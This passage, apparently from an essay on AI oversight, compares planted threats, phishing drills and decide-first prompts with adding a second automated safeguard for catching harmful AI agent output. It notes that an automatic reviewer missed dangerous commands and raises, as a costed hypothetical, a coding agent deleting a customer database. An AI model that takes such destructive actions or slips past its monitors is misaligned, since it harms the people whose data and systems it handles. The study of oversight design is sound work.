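When targets are harder to tell from their surroundings, planting cases seems mainly to make people more suspicious. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases against the usual practice of having two people read each scan, with the same total workload. When the imitation tumours were fairly realistic, people found more of them with planted cases, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed about the same. The paper also describes studies of cytologists and newly trained baggage screeners in which short bursts of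 frequent targets did raise d′.

An organisation may still need people to be more suspicious. When a safeguard makes failures rare, the main effect is that people become reluctant to raise an alarm, and planted threats that make them readier to do so counteract this. Whether that is worth the extra false alarms depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. Sending a healthy woman for more tests, for example, does much more harm than making a programmer read a harmless command twice.

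Testing people with planted cases also takes time. At the European airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image, and Buser and colleagues found that even a rough measure of one screener's performance took about 100 planted images. If 2.9% of permission prompts were planted, a programmer who answered 50 prompts a day would need about 14 working weeks to see 100 planted ones.

### Phishing drills

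Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four lessons or to a control group, and sent fake emails about once a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw their assigned lesson or, in the control group, an error page.

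The lessons reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. In the control group, about 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about a new holiday policy. The lessons cut clicks on one fake login warning by about two thirds but made almost no difference to clicks on the holiday email, the most convincing one.

An attacker may need only one person to click. If each employee's chance of clicking falls from 14% to 12%, the chance that at least one of 20 recipients clicks falls only from 95% to 92%.

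People barely read the lessons, which may explain part of this. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later than those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Completing several non-interactive lessons was associated with more clicking. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also found that employees who engaged with the educational page were more likely to keep clicking than those who dismissed it. The researchers suggest that drills without consequences may embolden people.

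The hospital trial tested the lesson more than the fake emails themselves, because everyone in the control group received the emails too, and some of them may have guessed what the error page meant. The trial can't show how people who never received fake emails would have behaved.

Ho and colleagues counted clicks, so an employee who stopped opening any links would have counted as a success. They did not test whether employees also became more suspicious of genuine emails, which other research gives reason to worry about. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes a study in which people who expected worse consequences treated more emails as phishing, including genuine ones. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a comparison of training methods, participants in every group were too suspicious. One participant rejected a genuine email from a mayor's office because the lesson had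 taught them that phishing emails appeal to authority.

A warning may help employees as much as training in how to spot fake emails. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment from *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) in which trained employees did no better than those who had only been warned about what would happen if they failed future tests. The warning did not explain how to recognise a fake email, so it probably worked by making employees more cautious.

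### Deciding before seeing the answer

Drills and planted threats interrupt people only occasionally, while a "cognitive forcing function" interrupts every decision. It might, for example, make a doctor write down her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. Buçinca and colleagues published a well-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice in 2021.

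*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the research since then. In one-off decisions, forcing people to think first kept them from accepting the AI's errors more reliably than explanations did. Explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three versions of forcing people to think failed to reduce the AI's influence. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the prompt most.

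People can follow fewer wrong answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a forcing function reduced these figures to 81% and 60%, overreliance would fall by 20 percentage points, but d′, which measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, would still be 0.62. Participants would also reject more right answers, so their accuracy would fall whenever the chatbot was right more than about 63% of the time. To show whether forcing improved people's judgment, a study has to report how often they followed right answers as well as wrong ones.

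The interruption takes users' time and tries their patience. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Users will probably switch the feature off if they can.

Unlike warnings, deciding first keeps the person doing the task. A radiologist who records her own reading of each scan gets practice, and her hospital gets a record of her accuracy without the AI, so it can notice a decline before the AI fails. This is a reason to expect long-term benefits, but experiments on single decisions can't confirm them. Deciding first also means doing the work twice, which makes little sense for someone who uses an agent to write a 2,000-line program. She could more easily write down what the program should do, and which files it should touch, before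 she looks at the result.

### More safeguards or better judges

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protection than on phishing training. They recommend password managers, which fill in a password only on the website it belongs to. A copy of a bank's login page may fool a customer, but its address is different, so the password manager does not fill in the password. Password managers detect this difference far more reliably than people do, and fatigue doesn't affect them.

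The argument extends to AI. Take the safeguard from the beginning of this section and suppose it is down 1% of the time. The company can either keep its users in practice, so that they still catch 60% of what reaches them, or let their catch rate fall to 20% and buy a second safeguard as good as the first. The averages per 10,000 outputs are:

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs that get through | If they are ten times as common while the first safeguard is down |
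|---|---|---|
| One safeguard, users out of practice | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| One safeguard, users in practice | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Two safeguards that fail independently, users out of practice | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Two safeguards that always go down together, users out of practice | 1.0 | 8.2 |

In the last row, the second safeguard still catches errors that the first misses while both are running.

The second safeguard is much better than keeping users in practice if it fails independently of the first. Practice is better only if failures coincide with a surge in danger and usually affect both safeguards. With these figures, about 70% of the first safeguard's failures would have to disable the second as well. The comparison also favors human judgment by assuming that practice fully restores the users' catch rate, which the hospital's lessons fell far short of doing.

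Defenders of human judgment reply that safeguards often share weaknesses. Two filters built on the same AI model may misread the same request, and one configuration mistake can disconnect both. In Casner's simulator, a single blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. In the example, users who had stayed in practice would halve the damage from an attack on a day when every safeguard failed, regardless of the yearly average.

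However, people share weaknesses with safeguards and with each other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research that found a second person tends to miss the same rare targets as the first. Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that its automatic reviewer had missed. People add most when they use evidence the safeguards don't have. A subpostmaster could check Horizon's figures independently by counting the cash and keeping her own paper records, but not by rereading the figures on its screen.

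If a safeguard fails visibly, a company may not need anyone's judgment, because it can stop the system until someone repairs the safeguard. An office can manage for an afternoon without its coding agent, for example. Judgment matters most when a safeguard fails silently or when stopping would be dangerous, as it would be for an airliner in mid-air.

For ordinary work, the decision can depend mainly on time. Suppose that staying in practice takes users ten extra seconds per output. Over 10,000 outputs that is about 28 hours. By the table's figures, this prevents 2.4 harmful outputs, or one for every 12 hours of work. If a typical harmful output is a broken link that takes five minutes to fix, a company would be right to accept the loss of judgment. If it is a deleted customer database, the 12 hours are worth spending, although a backup that the agent can't reach may protect the data in less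 time.
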